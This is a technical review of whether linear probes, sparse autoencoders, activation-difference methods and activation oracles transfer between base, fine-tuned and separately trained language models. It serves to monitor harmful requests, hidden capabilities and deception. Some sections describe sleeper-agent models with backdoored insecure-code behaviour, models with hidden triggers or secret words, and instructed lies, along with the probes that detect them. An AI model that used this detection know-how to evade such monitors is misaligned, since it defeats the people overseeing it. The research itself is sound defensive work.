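*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested this directly with four base models and two successors of each. The successors were the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with its R1 model. The probe detects whether a request is harmful, which is a property of the text and not an ability of the model.

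The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" The experiment had four steps.

1. Run each prompt through the base model and average the activations at one layer over the last eight tokens.
2. Train a linear probe on seven of eight groups of prompt types, and test it on the eighth. Repeat this for each group.
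3. Apply the same probe, with the same weights, constant and scaling, to the successor's activations.
4. Train a new probe on the successor for comparison.

Tsatsos also computed the mean difference between unsafe and safe prompts in each model, and measured the angle between the base model's direction and the successor's. The table lists this angle as "rotation", along with the AUROCs.

| Base model | Successor | Base probe on base | Base probe on successor | New probe on successor | Rotation |
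|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
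| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The directions rotated by 17° to 35°, but the base probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark not used in training, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

These figures make reuse look slightly better than it is, because the successors were easier to probe than their base models. On XSTest, the old probe scored 0.006 to 0.033 lower than a new one, which is still a small loss given that reuse avoids retraining. The estimates are also rough because they come from 450 prompts. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the data are compatible with a drop of 0.045 from the base model's score, or perhaps a little more.

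Distillation was a fairly demanding test of probe transfer. In an earlier run, Tsatsos compared base and successor activations prompt by prompt and found cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation. The similarities were at least 0.9998 in models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone. Those models had barely changed, so a probe's success on them would not have shown that it could transfer to a substantially changed model.

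### Why a rotated direction can keep the ranking

A rotation of 35° can hurt a probe less than the angle suggests, because the probe uses only the component of the activation along its own weights. Suppose activations have two dimensions, which vary independently within each class, each with a variance of 1. In the base model, unsafe prompts average 2 higher than safe ones in the first dimension and the same in the second. The best probe uses only the first dimension and has an AUROC of 0.92.

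Now suppose that further training adds a difference of 1.4 in the second dimension and does not change the first. The line from the safe average to the unsafe average turns by 35°, but the old probe gives every prompt the same score as before, so its AUROC is still 0.92. A new probe would use both dimensions and reach 0.96.

The old probe has therefore lost nothing compared with the base model, but it misses part of what the successor makes available. To measure how much, let $d'$ be the distance between the two classes' average scores, divided by the spread of scores within a class. If the classes are round clouds of equal size, then

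$$\frac{d'_{\text{old probe}}}{d'_{\text{new probe}}} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle of rotation. In the example, the old probe has a $d'$ of 2 and the new one 2.44, and the ratio is 0.82, the cosine of 35°. Even a rotation that adds nothing costs little. If training had turned the line by 35° and kept its length at 2, the old probe's AUROC would have dropped from 0.92 to 0.88.

For the four distilled models, the cosine predicts that the old probe will keep 82% to 86% of the new probe's separation, but Tsatsos found that it kept 88% to 98%. This suggests that part of the rotation was in directions that the probe doesn't use. Real classes also vary more in some directions than in others, which can raise the share that the old probe keeps. If the second dimension in the example had a standard deviation of 2 within each class, a new probe would gain much less from it, and the old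 one would keep 94% of the separation. The chat models showed no consistent difference from the prediction, and four distilled models are too few to show whether old probes generally keep more than the cosine predicts.

The angle of rotation was a poor guide to whether a probe still worked. The safety direction rotated by more than 30° in five of the eight successors, but their AUROCs changed by no more than 0.011. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation rotated these by amounts similar to the safety direction, so the rotation seems to be a general effect of the training.

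A developer therefore has to test the probe on labeled examples from the successor. Labeling is easy for harmful requests, because a prompt's label doesn't depend on the model. It is harder for a capability, because the label depends on whether the successor has the capability, which is what the developer is trying to find out.

### What the reused probe detects

On XSTest, the best text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.728, well below the base probes' 0.878 to 0.931. The gap was smaller on OR-Bench, where the text-only classifier scored 0.640 and the base probes scored 0.669 to 0.840. Llama's probe beat the text-only classifier there by only 0.03.

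OR-Bench includes 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but aren't. At their default threshold, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts on the base models, so the probes were partly detecting the appearance of harm. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%, even though their AUROCs had hardly changed. A developer would therefore have to recalibrate the threshold on each successor.

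There is a more basic reason not to read this as evidence about capability detectors. A request to build a bomb is harmful whichever model receives it, so a good harm probe should give the same answer before and after further training. A capability detector's score should change if the training has added the capability, for example by teaching the model to hack. Tsatsos's experiment shows that a probe's reading can stay the same after further training, but nobody has shown in the same way that a capability detector's score changes when the model's abilities do.

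Tsatsos cites one result closer to a hidden ability. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) studied knowledge that chat models refuse to give and found that linear probes trained on base models often worked on the instruction-tuned versions.

### Sleeper agents with a common base

Before these tests, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built a probe for sleeper agents in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024). The probe detects an inclination rather than an ability. They made it from only two short exchanges, which both ask the model whether it is a helpful AI, with the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They subtracted the activation for one exchange from the activation for the other and used the difference as a direction. This direction separated prompts that would make the model write insecure code from prompts that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 0.993.

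According to a note quoted by Tsatsos, directions like this transferred between sleeper agents with different hidden goals if the models came from the same base. They didn't transfer to a different base. For that, a developer would first need a map between the activation spaces, such as those in Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. When the researchers instead refitted the probe on each model with the same generic questions, it worked on every sleeper agent they tried, whatever the base.

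As a control, the researchers applied the method to Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, and the direction did not separate triggering prompts from ordinary ones. But the best of 1,000 random directions in the sleeper agent had an AUROC of 0.953. The difference between the two kinds of prompt must have been very prominent in the activations for a random direction to do so well. The researchers suspect this prominence may come from the way they inserted the hidden behaviour, in which case it might not appear in a model that became deceptive by itself.

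### Reusing an autoencoder

Training a sparse autoencoder takes much more compute than training a probe, so reusing one saves more. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one on the base version of Mistral-7B in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. They then replaced the chat version's activations at a middle layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. On their scale, 100% means the replacement doesn't worsen the predictions, and 0% means it worsens them as much as setting the activations to zero. The base model's autoencoder scored 98.85%, almost the same as the 99.01% for one trained on the chat model.

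The method failed badly with Gemma v1 2B. The base model's autoencoder scored about 25% on the chat version, while the chat model's own scored 99%. The weights of the two versions were unusually far apart, which a developer could check before reusing anything. *Do sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transfer*, a separate project, also found that autoencoders still worked well on a fine-tuned Mistral-7B but performed much worse on a fine-tuned Gemma-2b. It adds that some individual features may transfer even when the autoencoder as a whole doesn't.

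Even with Mistral-7B, where the transfer succeeded, the base model's autoencoder couldn't reconstruct a few extremely large activations. These make up less than 1% of the total and occur mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. Kissane and colleagues largely fixed this by training the autoencoder on another 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, compared with the 800 million used to train a new one.

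An autoencoder can reconstruct a new model's activations well even when some of its features no longer respond to the same things. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) studied six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. Moving a base autoencoder from web text to conversations increased the unexplained part of the activations by about 5%, and moving it from the base model to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%. But at the tokens where the two models' activations differed most, only about 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both.

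They examined refusal, which is a behaviour rather than an ability, in the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. For each version, they listed the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists. When they built a direction from the chat model's features and removed it from the chat model, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. When they instead removed a direction built from the base model's features, the share fell only to about 70%.

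So a developer could successfully reuse a whole dictionary and still pick the wrong feature from it. This is consistent with the success of the harm probes, because the base model already represents whether a request is harmful, while later training adds the refusal of such requests. A detector built only on the base model would have the same problem with a capability that first appears in the successor, because it has no example of that capability.

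### Differences on unrelated text

Another approach is to look directly at what the further training changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use a base model, its fine-tuned version and 10,000 samples of ordinary web text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They run both models on the text and average the difference between their activations at each of the first five token positions:

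$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $h_{i,j}$ is the middle-layer activation at position $j$ of sample $i$, and $N$ is 10,000. To interpret the difference, the researchers turn it into words, using the logit lens or a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever concept they insert. They also use the difference to steer the fine-tuned model.

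One model acquired a preference for cats after being trained only on sequences of numbers. Decoding the difference between its activations and the base model's gave the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers used this difference to steer the model as it wrote a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cat coffee.

To test this systematically, they gave these results to GPT-5, let it send five prompts to both models, and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. It identified the broad purpose for 91% of 33 model organisms, compared with 39% when it could send 50 prompts but had no activation differences. The organisms had learned false facts, bad advice, a word game or the fondness for cats. None had learned a skill such as hacking.

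The method depends on the fine-tuning data being narrow. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its error by always shifting its predictions towards baking, even on unrelated text. To check this, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's component along the difference with the base model's. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, while predictions of ordinary text got better in two of them.

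When the training data included an equal amount of unrelated text, the traces mostly disappeared, and no agent scored above 2 out of 5 on average. Broad chat training left little or no trace even without the added text. This method would therefore probably be of little use to a developer whose model learned to hack during general training on code and conversation.

### Adapters that describe a weight change

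In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) train a model to describe its own fine-tuning. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, uses an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model.

1. Fine-tune thousands of copies of one base model, each on a different known topic.
2. Train a single adapter so that any of these copies, with the adapter added, correctly answers the question "What topic were you trained on?"
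3. Add the adapter to a new fine-tuned copy and ask it the same question.

In the main test, each copy had a hidden interest that appeared only after a trigger, a code beginning with three particular digits. For example, one copy brought up the NBA in an answer about language models, but only after the right code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on another 100. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. Although the question didn't contain the trigger, copies with the adapter averaged 4.76 for Qwen3-4B and 4.82 for Gemma3-4B, compared with 1.21 and 1.12 without it.

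The adapter still worked when the researchers changed the trigger to an invisible character. It also worked on copies of Gemma3-4B in which fine-tuning had changed all the weights, but less well on copies of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned the same way.

The topic adapter did not generalize to other kinds of training. For Qwen3-4B, it scored 1.25 at summarising invented news events that copies of the model had learned about, while a second adapter trained on such copies scored 4.22. The news adapter scored 1.22 on hidden topics. An adapter trained to report the trigger instead of the topic got 0 out of 100 right in all five models.

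The adapter learns from many models with known differences, as a capability detector would also need to. But a developer would have to produce thousands of copies of the base model with different known skills. The adapters did badly outside the kind of task they were trained on, so one trained on topics is unlikely to answer questions about skills.

### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains a question, the number of the layer that the activations come from, and a placeholder token for each activation. At an early layer, the researchers add each activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at the matching placeholder:

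$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The formula rescales $v$ to the length of $h$, so activations from different layers have a similar influence.

The training set has about a million examples. In some, the oracle answers questions about the target model's instructions, such as what tone to adopt. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicts the words before or after the ones that produced the activations. All the activations come from the original model. The researchers then used the oracle, without further training, on fine-tuned versions of that model.

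The hardest test involved 20 models, each with a secret word that it would hint at but never output. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, models followed hidden instructions given in coded form. The oracle recovered these instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method, but prompting the models worked better than either.

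The oracle also received activation differences from models trained to give risky or harmful advice. It scored about 2 out of 5, the same as Minder and colleagues' method, which means it identified the subject of the training. Chat data made up half of these models' training data and 90% of the secret-word models', so the results depend less on traces of narrow training than those of Minder and colleagues' tests.

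Oracles make mistakes that a probe can't, because an oracle is itself a capable language model and may add its own conclusions. In a summary of the work, Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several details about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle might make that inference itself and report it as the model's. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists three known faults: false answers, answers too vague to check, and answers the oracle gets by reconstructing the text that produced the activations, which anyone could have read directly.

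Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracle often guesses wrongly and usually gives an answer even when it has little evidence. Asking for a confidence rating doesn't help, since *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) found no useful signal in the ratings oracles give. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that may fail to report particular concepts even when the activations contain them, so a concept may be present even if the oracle doesn't mention it.

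The oracle test that comes closest to measuring an ability is one of factual recall. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. When they asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food, it was right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of these questions correctly when asked directly. But the fine-tuned models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions, so the facts may not have been stored in a form that the oracle could easily read.

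## Carrying a detector to a separately trained model

A successor inherits its base model's activation coordinates, so a probe trained on the base model often still works on it. Separately trained models don't share coordinates, so developers need a way to compare the models' activations before they can use one model's probe on another. Researchers have transferred probes for truth, sentiment and deception between model families, with some loss in performance. The closest test involving a capability used steering to transfer a reasoning skill and did not involve a detector.

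### Why a direction can't be copied

*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) compares five small models from five developers. An activation in Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536 numbers, while one in OLMo-1B has 2,048. A probe has one weight for each number, so a Qwen probe can't score an OLMo activation. The models also range from 17 to 49 layers, so the tenth layer of one may not have the same function as the tenth layer of another.

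Activations in Pythia-1.4B and OLMo-1B both have 2,048 numbers, so a probe trained on Pythia would give an OLMo activation a score. The score would be meaningless because the axes are arbitrary. Training rewards the right output, and many sets of axes give the same output. For example, if you rotated every activation at one layer of a model and adjusted the later layers to undo the rotation, the model would write exactly the same text, but a probe trained before the change would fail.

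### The transfer rule

Suppose we can calculate, from the target model's activation $h_B$ for some text, the activation $h_A$ that the source model computes for the same text:

$$h_A = M h_B + b$$

Here $M$ is a matrix and $b$ a fixed vector. The source model's probe gives the score $w \cdot h_A$. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

$$w \cdot h_A = w \cdot (M h_B + b) = (M^{\top} w) \cdot h_B + w \cdot b$$

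The last term, $w \cdot b$, is the same for every text, so $M^{\top} w$ works as a probe on the target. The developer transfers a probe by multiplying it by the transpose of the matrix that maps target to source. The constant term doesn't affect the AUROC, but it shifts every score, so the developer has to adjust the cut-off.

The two-dimensional example used earlier to explain the Fisher discriminant shows the difference this makes. In the source model, negatives centre on $(0,0)$ and positives on $(2,2)$, the variances within each class are 1 and 4, and the best probe is $(2,\ 0.5)$, with an AUROC of 0.94. Let $b$ be zero and

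$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The target's first number is then the source's second with its sign reversed, and the target's second is the source's first. In the target, the positives therefore centre on $(-2,\ 2)$ and the variances are 4 and 1.

1. The copied probe $(2,\ 0.5)$ gives the positives an average score of $-4 + 1 = -3$ and the negatives 0. It ranks most pairs the wrong way round, and its AUROC is 0.30.
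2. The transferred probe is $M^{\top}(2,\ 0.5) = (-0.5,\ 2)$. It gives the positives an average score of $1 + 4 = 5$, and its AUROC is 0.94 again.

A steering direction is a movement in the source's space, so the developer has to apply the map from source to target. For a rotation, as in this example, this gives the same answer as the rule for probes, but the two rules give different answers if the map stretches some dimensions. Suppose the target records the second dimension at ten times the source's scale. The right probe for the target is $(2,\ 0.05)$, which keeps the AUROC of 0.94. Moving the probe as if it were a steering direction would give $(2,\ 5)$, which relies mostly on the noisier dimension and has an AUROC of 0.77. Sadeghi and Becker tried both rules on real models and found that probes and steering directions each transferred well only under their own rule.

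### Fitting the map

To find $M$ and $b$, researchers run both models on the same texts and record the pairs of activations. The texts need no labels and can have nothing to do with the property that the probe detects. The usual method is ridge regression, which chooses the map that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert M h_{B,i} + b - h_{A,i} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert M \rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of texts. The first part is the average error in predicting the source's activations. The second penalises large entries in $M$, to keep the map from fitting accidents of the sample. Some such limit is necessary because a map between two models with 2,048 numbers each has about 4.2 million entries.

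The penalty shrinks the map most in the dimensions where the texts vary least. Suppose each number in the target equals the corresponding number in the source. If the fitting texts have a variance of 1 in the first dimension and 0.01 in the second, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the fitted map keeps 91% of the first dimension and 9% of the second. Encyclopedia articles may vary little in the dimensions that matter for exploiting software, so a map fitted on them could lose most of the information a hacking probe uses.

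A stricter method allows only rotations and reflections, which leave all lengths and angles as they are. This is called an orthogonal Procrustes map, and it has an exact solution. Let the rows of $X_A$ and $X_B$ be the two models' activations for the same texts, each with its average subtracted. The singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, gives

$$X_A^{\top} X_B = U \Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad M = U V^{\top}$$

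A rotation can't shrink a rarely used dimension to nothing, and it takes fewer texts to fit because it has fewer free parameters. But it can't correct for a dimension that one model stretches and the other doesn't. When the models have different widths, researchers also have to choose which dimensions of each to match.

### How much of a probe survives

Sadeghi and Becker fitted ridge maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using 12,800 sentences and half-sentences from Wikipedia. They then carried probes for truthfulness and sentiment between the models in all six directions. Truthfulness and sentiment are properties of a text, not abilities. They fitted the maps without using any of the texts that trained or tested the probes.

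The carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target's own probes. If the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97, which is 0.47 above chance, a carried probe that keeps 85% of that margin has an AUROC of 0.90. This measure somewhat understates the loss, because AUROCs near 1 leave little room for differences. The carried probes kept 65% to 79% of the separation $d'$.

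They did this with fairly inaccurate maps. The maps accounted for 48% to 70% of the variation in activations on neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the true and false answers and the reviews. A probe uses a single direction, so it can still work when the map gets much of the rest wrong. Steering with a carried mean difference had 44% to 93% of the effect of steering with the target's own, and in 11 of the 12 cases it kept a smaller share than the carried probe did. The 12 cases involve only three models, so they amount to much less than 12 independent tests.

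The researchers also tested a probe for something closer to an ability. Each model answered 4,000 trivia questions six times, with "I don't know" allowed, and they trained the probe to predict which questions the model failed to answer correctly even once. This probe kept 89% to 96% of the target probe's above-chance performance when carried to another model, more than the probes for truth and sentiment did.

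However, the model had declined to answer 68% to 92% of the questions that it did not answer correctly. The probe could therefore do well by predicting when a model will say "I don't know". The three models also failed on many of the same questions. Their agreement was between 0.56 and 0.65, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A probe that detected obscure questions would transfer well between such models even if it detected nothing about what each model knows.

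Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, transferred probes between models of different sizes in the same family. They trained maps between the two models' activations in both directions at once, and penalised the maps if converting an activation to the other model and back changed it. On eight tasks that involved classifying properties of texts, a probe transferred from the 70-million-parameter Pythia to the 160-million-parameter version was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model.

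They also tested the maps by running a text through the first part of one model, translating the activations, and finishing the computation in the other. On its own, the smaller GPT-2 model had an error of 3.07 in predicting the next token, and the larger one had 2.77. When the smaller model did the first part and the larger one finished, the error was 3.08, so the larger model couldn't make up for what the smaller one had not computed.

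A probe moved from a small model to a larger one is limited in a similar way. If the small model's activations have 2,000 numbers and the large model's have 3,000, the map reduces 3,000 dimensions to at most 2,000, and the probe can't detect anything in the dimensions that the map discards. Chen and colleagues found this limit when they transferred whole sparse autoencoders. The autoencoder transferred from Gemma-2 2B to 9B left between 21% and 42% of the variation in activations unexplained. Still, in the Pythia models, training a new autoencoder from a transferred one took 30% to 50% less computation to reach high accuracy than training from scratch.

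### Whether a rotation is enough

If two models differed only by a rotation, developers could fit a map between them with few texts and use one rule for both probes and steering. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, found that models nearly do differ only by a rotation in the directions that promote particular words. In 23 language models from five families, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to write each word, either immediately or later.

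They then took 17 of these models and paired ones of similar size from different families. For each pair, they fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to carry over the directions for 300 others. On average, adding a rotated direction to the second model steered it towards the word 92% as well as using the best unrestricted linear map. The method also worked between text and images. The researchers subtracted the direction for "dog" from the direction for "elephant" in a Llama model that had only ever processed text, and rotated the result into a model that describes pictures. When they added it to that model's representation of a photo of a dog, the model reported an elephant.

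These directions concern what a model will write, so some of the agreement may come from the vocabulary itself. To check, Murphy and Brostow compared how the models arrange 1,456 words relative to one another, using a score of 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated arrangements. The directions scored 0.50 at the first layer and 0.78 near the end, while the models' output vocabularies alone scored 0.64. The layers in between therefore add to the agreement. However, transferring the direction for the word "exploit" between models does not show whether either model can write an exploit.

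Gabriel and colleagues had less success with rotations when they compared activations for whole texts. They reduced each model's activations to 100 principal components and rotated those of all five models towards their common average. To test the alignment, they took a new text's position in one model and looked for the nearest of 32 texts in another. At the final layer, the nearest was the same text 91% to 93% of the time with rotations, compared with 82% to 85% with a separate linear map between each pair of models. In the middle layers, where probes often work best, the match was correct only 26% to 40% of the time with rotations and 56% to 67% with linear maps.

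The two studies don't contradict each other, because one compared directions for thousands of words, while the other compared activations for short texts and used only 128 texts to fit each map. But a developer shouldn't assume that a rotation will be enough to transfer a probe at the layer where the probe works.

The kind of text used for fitting matters too. Gabriel and colleagues first fitted the shared space on eight kinds of ordinary English. It worked just as well for commands and lists, which were not in the fitting texts, identifying the right one of ten texts 90% of the time, but for mathematical expressions it did so only 30% of the time. When they added source code and other languages to the fitting texts, accuracy on new examples of those kinds rose from 45% to 84%, while accuracy on ordinary English fell by only two percentage points. So a developer with a probe for hacking should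 presumably fit the map on text that contains code, although this creates a problem discussed below.

### Which layers to match

Building a map also requires choosing a layer from each model. The simplest choice is two layers at the same relative depth. Sadeghi and Becker used layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma, both about 44% of the way through. Chen and colleagues instead chose a layer in the smaller model and measured which layer of the larger one correlated most strongly with it.

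Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, let the map combine several layers. For each layer of the model that has the probe, a small network uses the new model's activations for the prompt to assign a weight to each of the new model's layers. The map then translates the weighted sum of those layers' activations into the space of the model that has the probe. The researchers trained these maps on about a thousand conversations for 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

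The learned weights mostly followed relative depth but spread over a band of neighbouring layers. Forcing the map to use only the most heavily weighted layer made it less accurate. The weights also changed from prompt to prompt, and maps with fixed weights did worse. It may therefore be a mistake to look for a single layer in a new model that corresponds to the layer where a probe was trained.

The gain for probes was small. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model will answer a trivia question wrongly, which depends on both the question and what the model knows. Carried to another model, the probes had average AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.69, depending on which of the two models was larger, compared with 0.65 to 0.66 when layers were matched by relative depth. A detector trained directly on a model can score much higher. *ACTMAP* (Dardini and Calegari, 2026) reports 0.86 to 0.89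 on the same collection of trivia questions for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, although its detector has the advantage of reading activations produced while the model writes its answer.

### Transfer without a fitted map

Dardini and Calegari also tried their detector on new models, with very poor results. It predicts whether a particular answer is correct. While a model writes an answer, they record its activations at every layer and token. They then average neighbouring numbers in each activation until 128 remain, average neighbouring layers until 32 remain, and replace the sequence of tokens with 12 statistics, such as the average over each quarter of the answer. The result has the same shape for every model, and a small classifier uses it to estimate the probability that the answer is correct.

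The detector had an average AUROC of 0.868 on two sets of trivia questions and one of grade-school mathematics when it was trained and tested on Qwen3-32B. When tested on models it wasn't trained on, it did little better than guessing, which scores 0.5. A detector trained on Qwen3-8B and applied unchanged to the 32B model scored 0.520, the reverse scored 0.517, and a detector trained on two model families and tested on a third scored 0.510.

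These results are compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's because the two studies moved their detectors in different ways. Giving two models' activations the same shape doesn't give them the same axes. In Qwen3-8B, the fifth of the 128 values is the average of the numbers from 129 to 160, and there is no reason for the fifth value in the 32B model to have the same meaning. Applying the detector unchanged is like copying the probe $(2,\ 0.5)$ in the two-dimensional example. The failure shows that a developer needs some way to match the axes, even within one model family, but it isn't evidence against transfer with a map.

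The detector also transferred poorly from trivia to mathematics, a weakness that even a perfect map into another model wouldn't fix. Within a single model, it transferred well from one set of trivia questions to another, with an AUROC of 0.84, but scored only 0.62 when trained on trivia and tested on mathematics.

Relative representations avoid the problem of axes without fitting a map. Researchers choose a fixed list of texts, called anchors, and run them through each model. They then describe any other activation $h$ by its cosine similarity to each anchor's activation $a_k$ in the same model:

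$$r_k = \frac{h \cdot a_k}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert a_k \rVert}$$

With 48 anchors, every activation in every model becomes a list of 48 numbers, and the seventh number is its cosine similarity to the seventh anchor. Rotating a model's whole activation space doesn't change these numbers. In the two-dimensional example, the activation $(2,\ 2)$ has a cosine of 0.71 with an anchor at $(1,\ 0)$. In the target model, the two vectors become $(-2,\ 2)$ and $(0,\ 1)$, and their cosine is still 0.71. But if one model stretches some dimensions, the cosines change.

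*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) applied this method to deception, which is a behaviour rather than an ability. It compared honest answers and instructed lies about 24 facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. Probes trained on one model and tested on another had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.98, averaging 0.933.

That average is probably too high. All the lies came from the same role-playing instruction, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. A probe could tell them apart by the template, which was the same for every model. When Nyoma trained probes on role-playing lies and tested them on lies told in a bluffing game, or the other way round, the average between families fell to 0.821. Both formats still include a request to mislead someone, so the probe may be detecting that request rather than the lie.

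Another problem was that the prompts for lies were longer, so Nyoma added filler to the honest ones until they matched. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still worked, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but the pairs involving Phi-3 failed or reversed. From Qwen to Phi-3, the AUROC dropped from 0.96 to almost 0. Phi-3 responded unusually strongly to the filler, so the cause of these failures is unclear. The study used only 24 facts and three small models, so it shows that relative representations can carry some signal between model families, but not that they can carry a general deception detector.

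### Moving a reasoning skill

Experiments with a method called Unlock come closest to transferring something about an ability. The method moves a steering direction for step-by-step problem solving from one model to another.

1. Run the source model on a set of problems twice, once with a prompt that asks only for the answer and once with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. Use the difference in activations as a direction.
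2. Fit a map from source to target on the activations for those problems, restricted to a small number of dimensions.
3. Apply the map to the direction, and add the result to the target's activations while it answers the prompt that asks only for the answer.

The table shows the percentage of grade-school mathematics problems solved by five target models. All except those in the last column are base models.

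| Target | Source | Answer-only prompt | Answer-only prompt with direction | Step-by-step prompt | Chat version, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | 9.2 | 56.0 | 64.4 | 58.1 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | Qwen1.5 7B | 16.0 | 74.4 | 77.3 | 74.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B | OLMo-2 1B | 10.0 | 63.4 | 53.8 | 79.4 |
| OLMo-2 7B | OLMo-2 13B | 10.0 | 36.1 | 53.8 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | 5.8 | 9.5 | 13.3 | 60.3 |
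| Gemma-2 9B | Gemma-2 2B | 3.0 | 60.1 | 66.6 | 87.6 |

The direction mostly does what a better prompt would do. It greatly raised the score in models that could already reason step by step when asked, but barely raised it in Gemma-2 2B, which couldn't reliably reason that way before its chat training. Success therefore depended on whether the target had learned a latent capability in pretraining that the direction could bring out.

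A second experiment used a skill that prompting alone doesn't fully bring out. The researchers took the difference between the chat and base versions of Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems and transferred it to the 14B base model. The 14B model's score on a set of exam questions rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the 67.8% of its own chat version. The comparison with the chat version is weak because the 4B chat model scored 75.6% on the same questions, which suggests that something about the test lowered the larger chat model's score. The gain over the base model is more convincing because it also appeared on three other sets of mathematics problems.

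A rise in the target's score is better evidence of an ability than a probe's score would be, because the target actually solves the problems. The method is in effect another form of elicitation. A failure is much harder to interpret. OLMo-2 7B gained 53 percentage points with a direction from the 1B model but only 26 with one from the 13B model, although its abilities were the same both times. The best layers, strength and number of dimensions also differed between models and tasks. A developer who tried only one source or one setting could easily conclude, wrongly, that a latent ability was absent.

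The experiments also didn't use the direction as a detector. Under the transfer rule, a developer could carry it over as a probe, but the probe would distinguish prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning from prompts that don't. It would presumably give similar results in Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B, since both models can distinguish those prompts.

### What shared representations imply for abilities

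These results fit the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, models converge on similar representations of the world as they grow, even when they learn from different data. Murphy and Brostow's results support a version of this for the directions that promote words, although agreement between the language model families they tested stopped rising at around a billion parameters. Gabriel and colleagues found clear agreement even between transformers and Mamba, which doesn't use attention.

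If models represent texts similarly, a developer can expect probes for properties of texts to transfer, but the models may still differ in what they can do with those texts. In Gabriel and colleagues' shared space, a question's position seemed to predict whether Pythia would answer it correctly, but the space was only separating arithmetic questions from factual ones. Pythia failed all 24 arithmetic questions and answered 21 of 24 factual ones correctly, so neighbouring questions had the same result 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among the factual questions alone, the figure was 83%, compared with 77% by chance, which is too small a difference to be meaningful with 24 questions.

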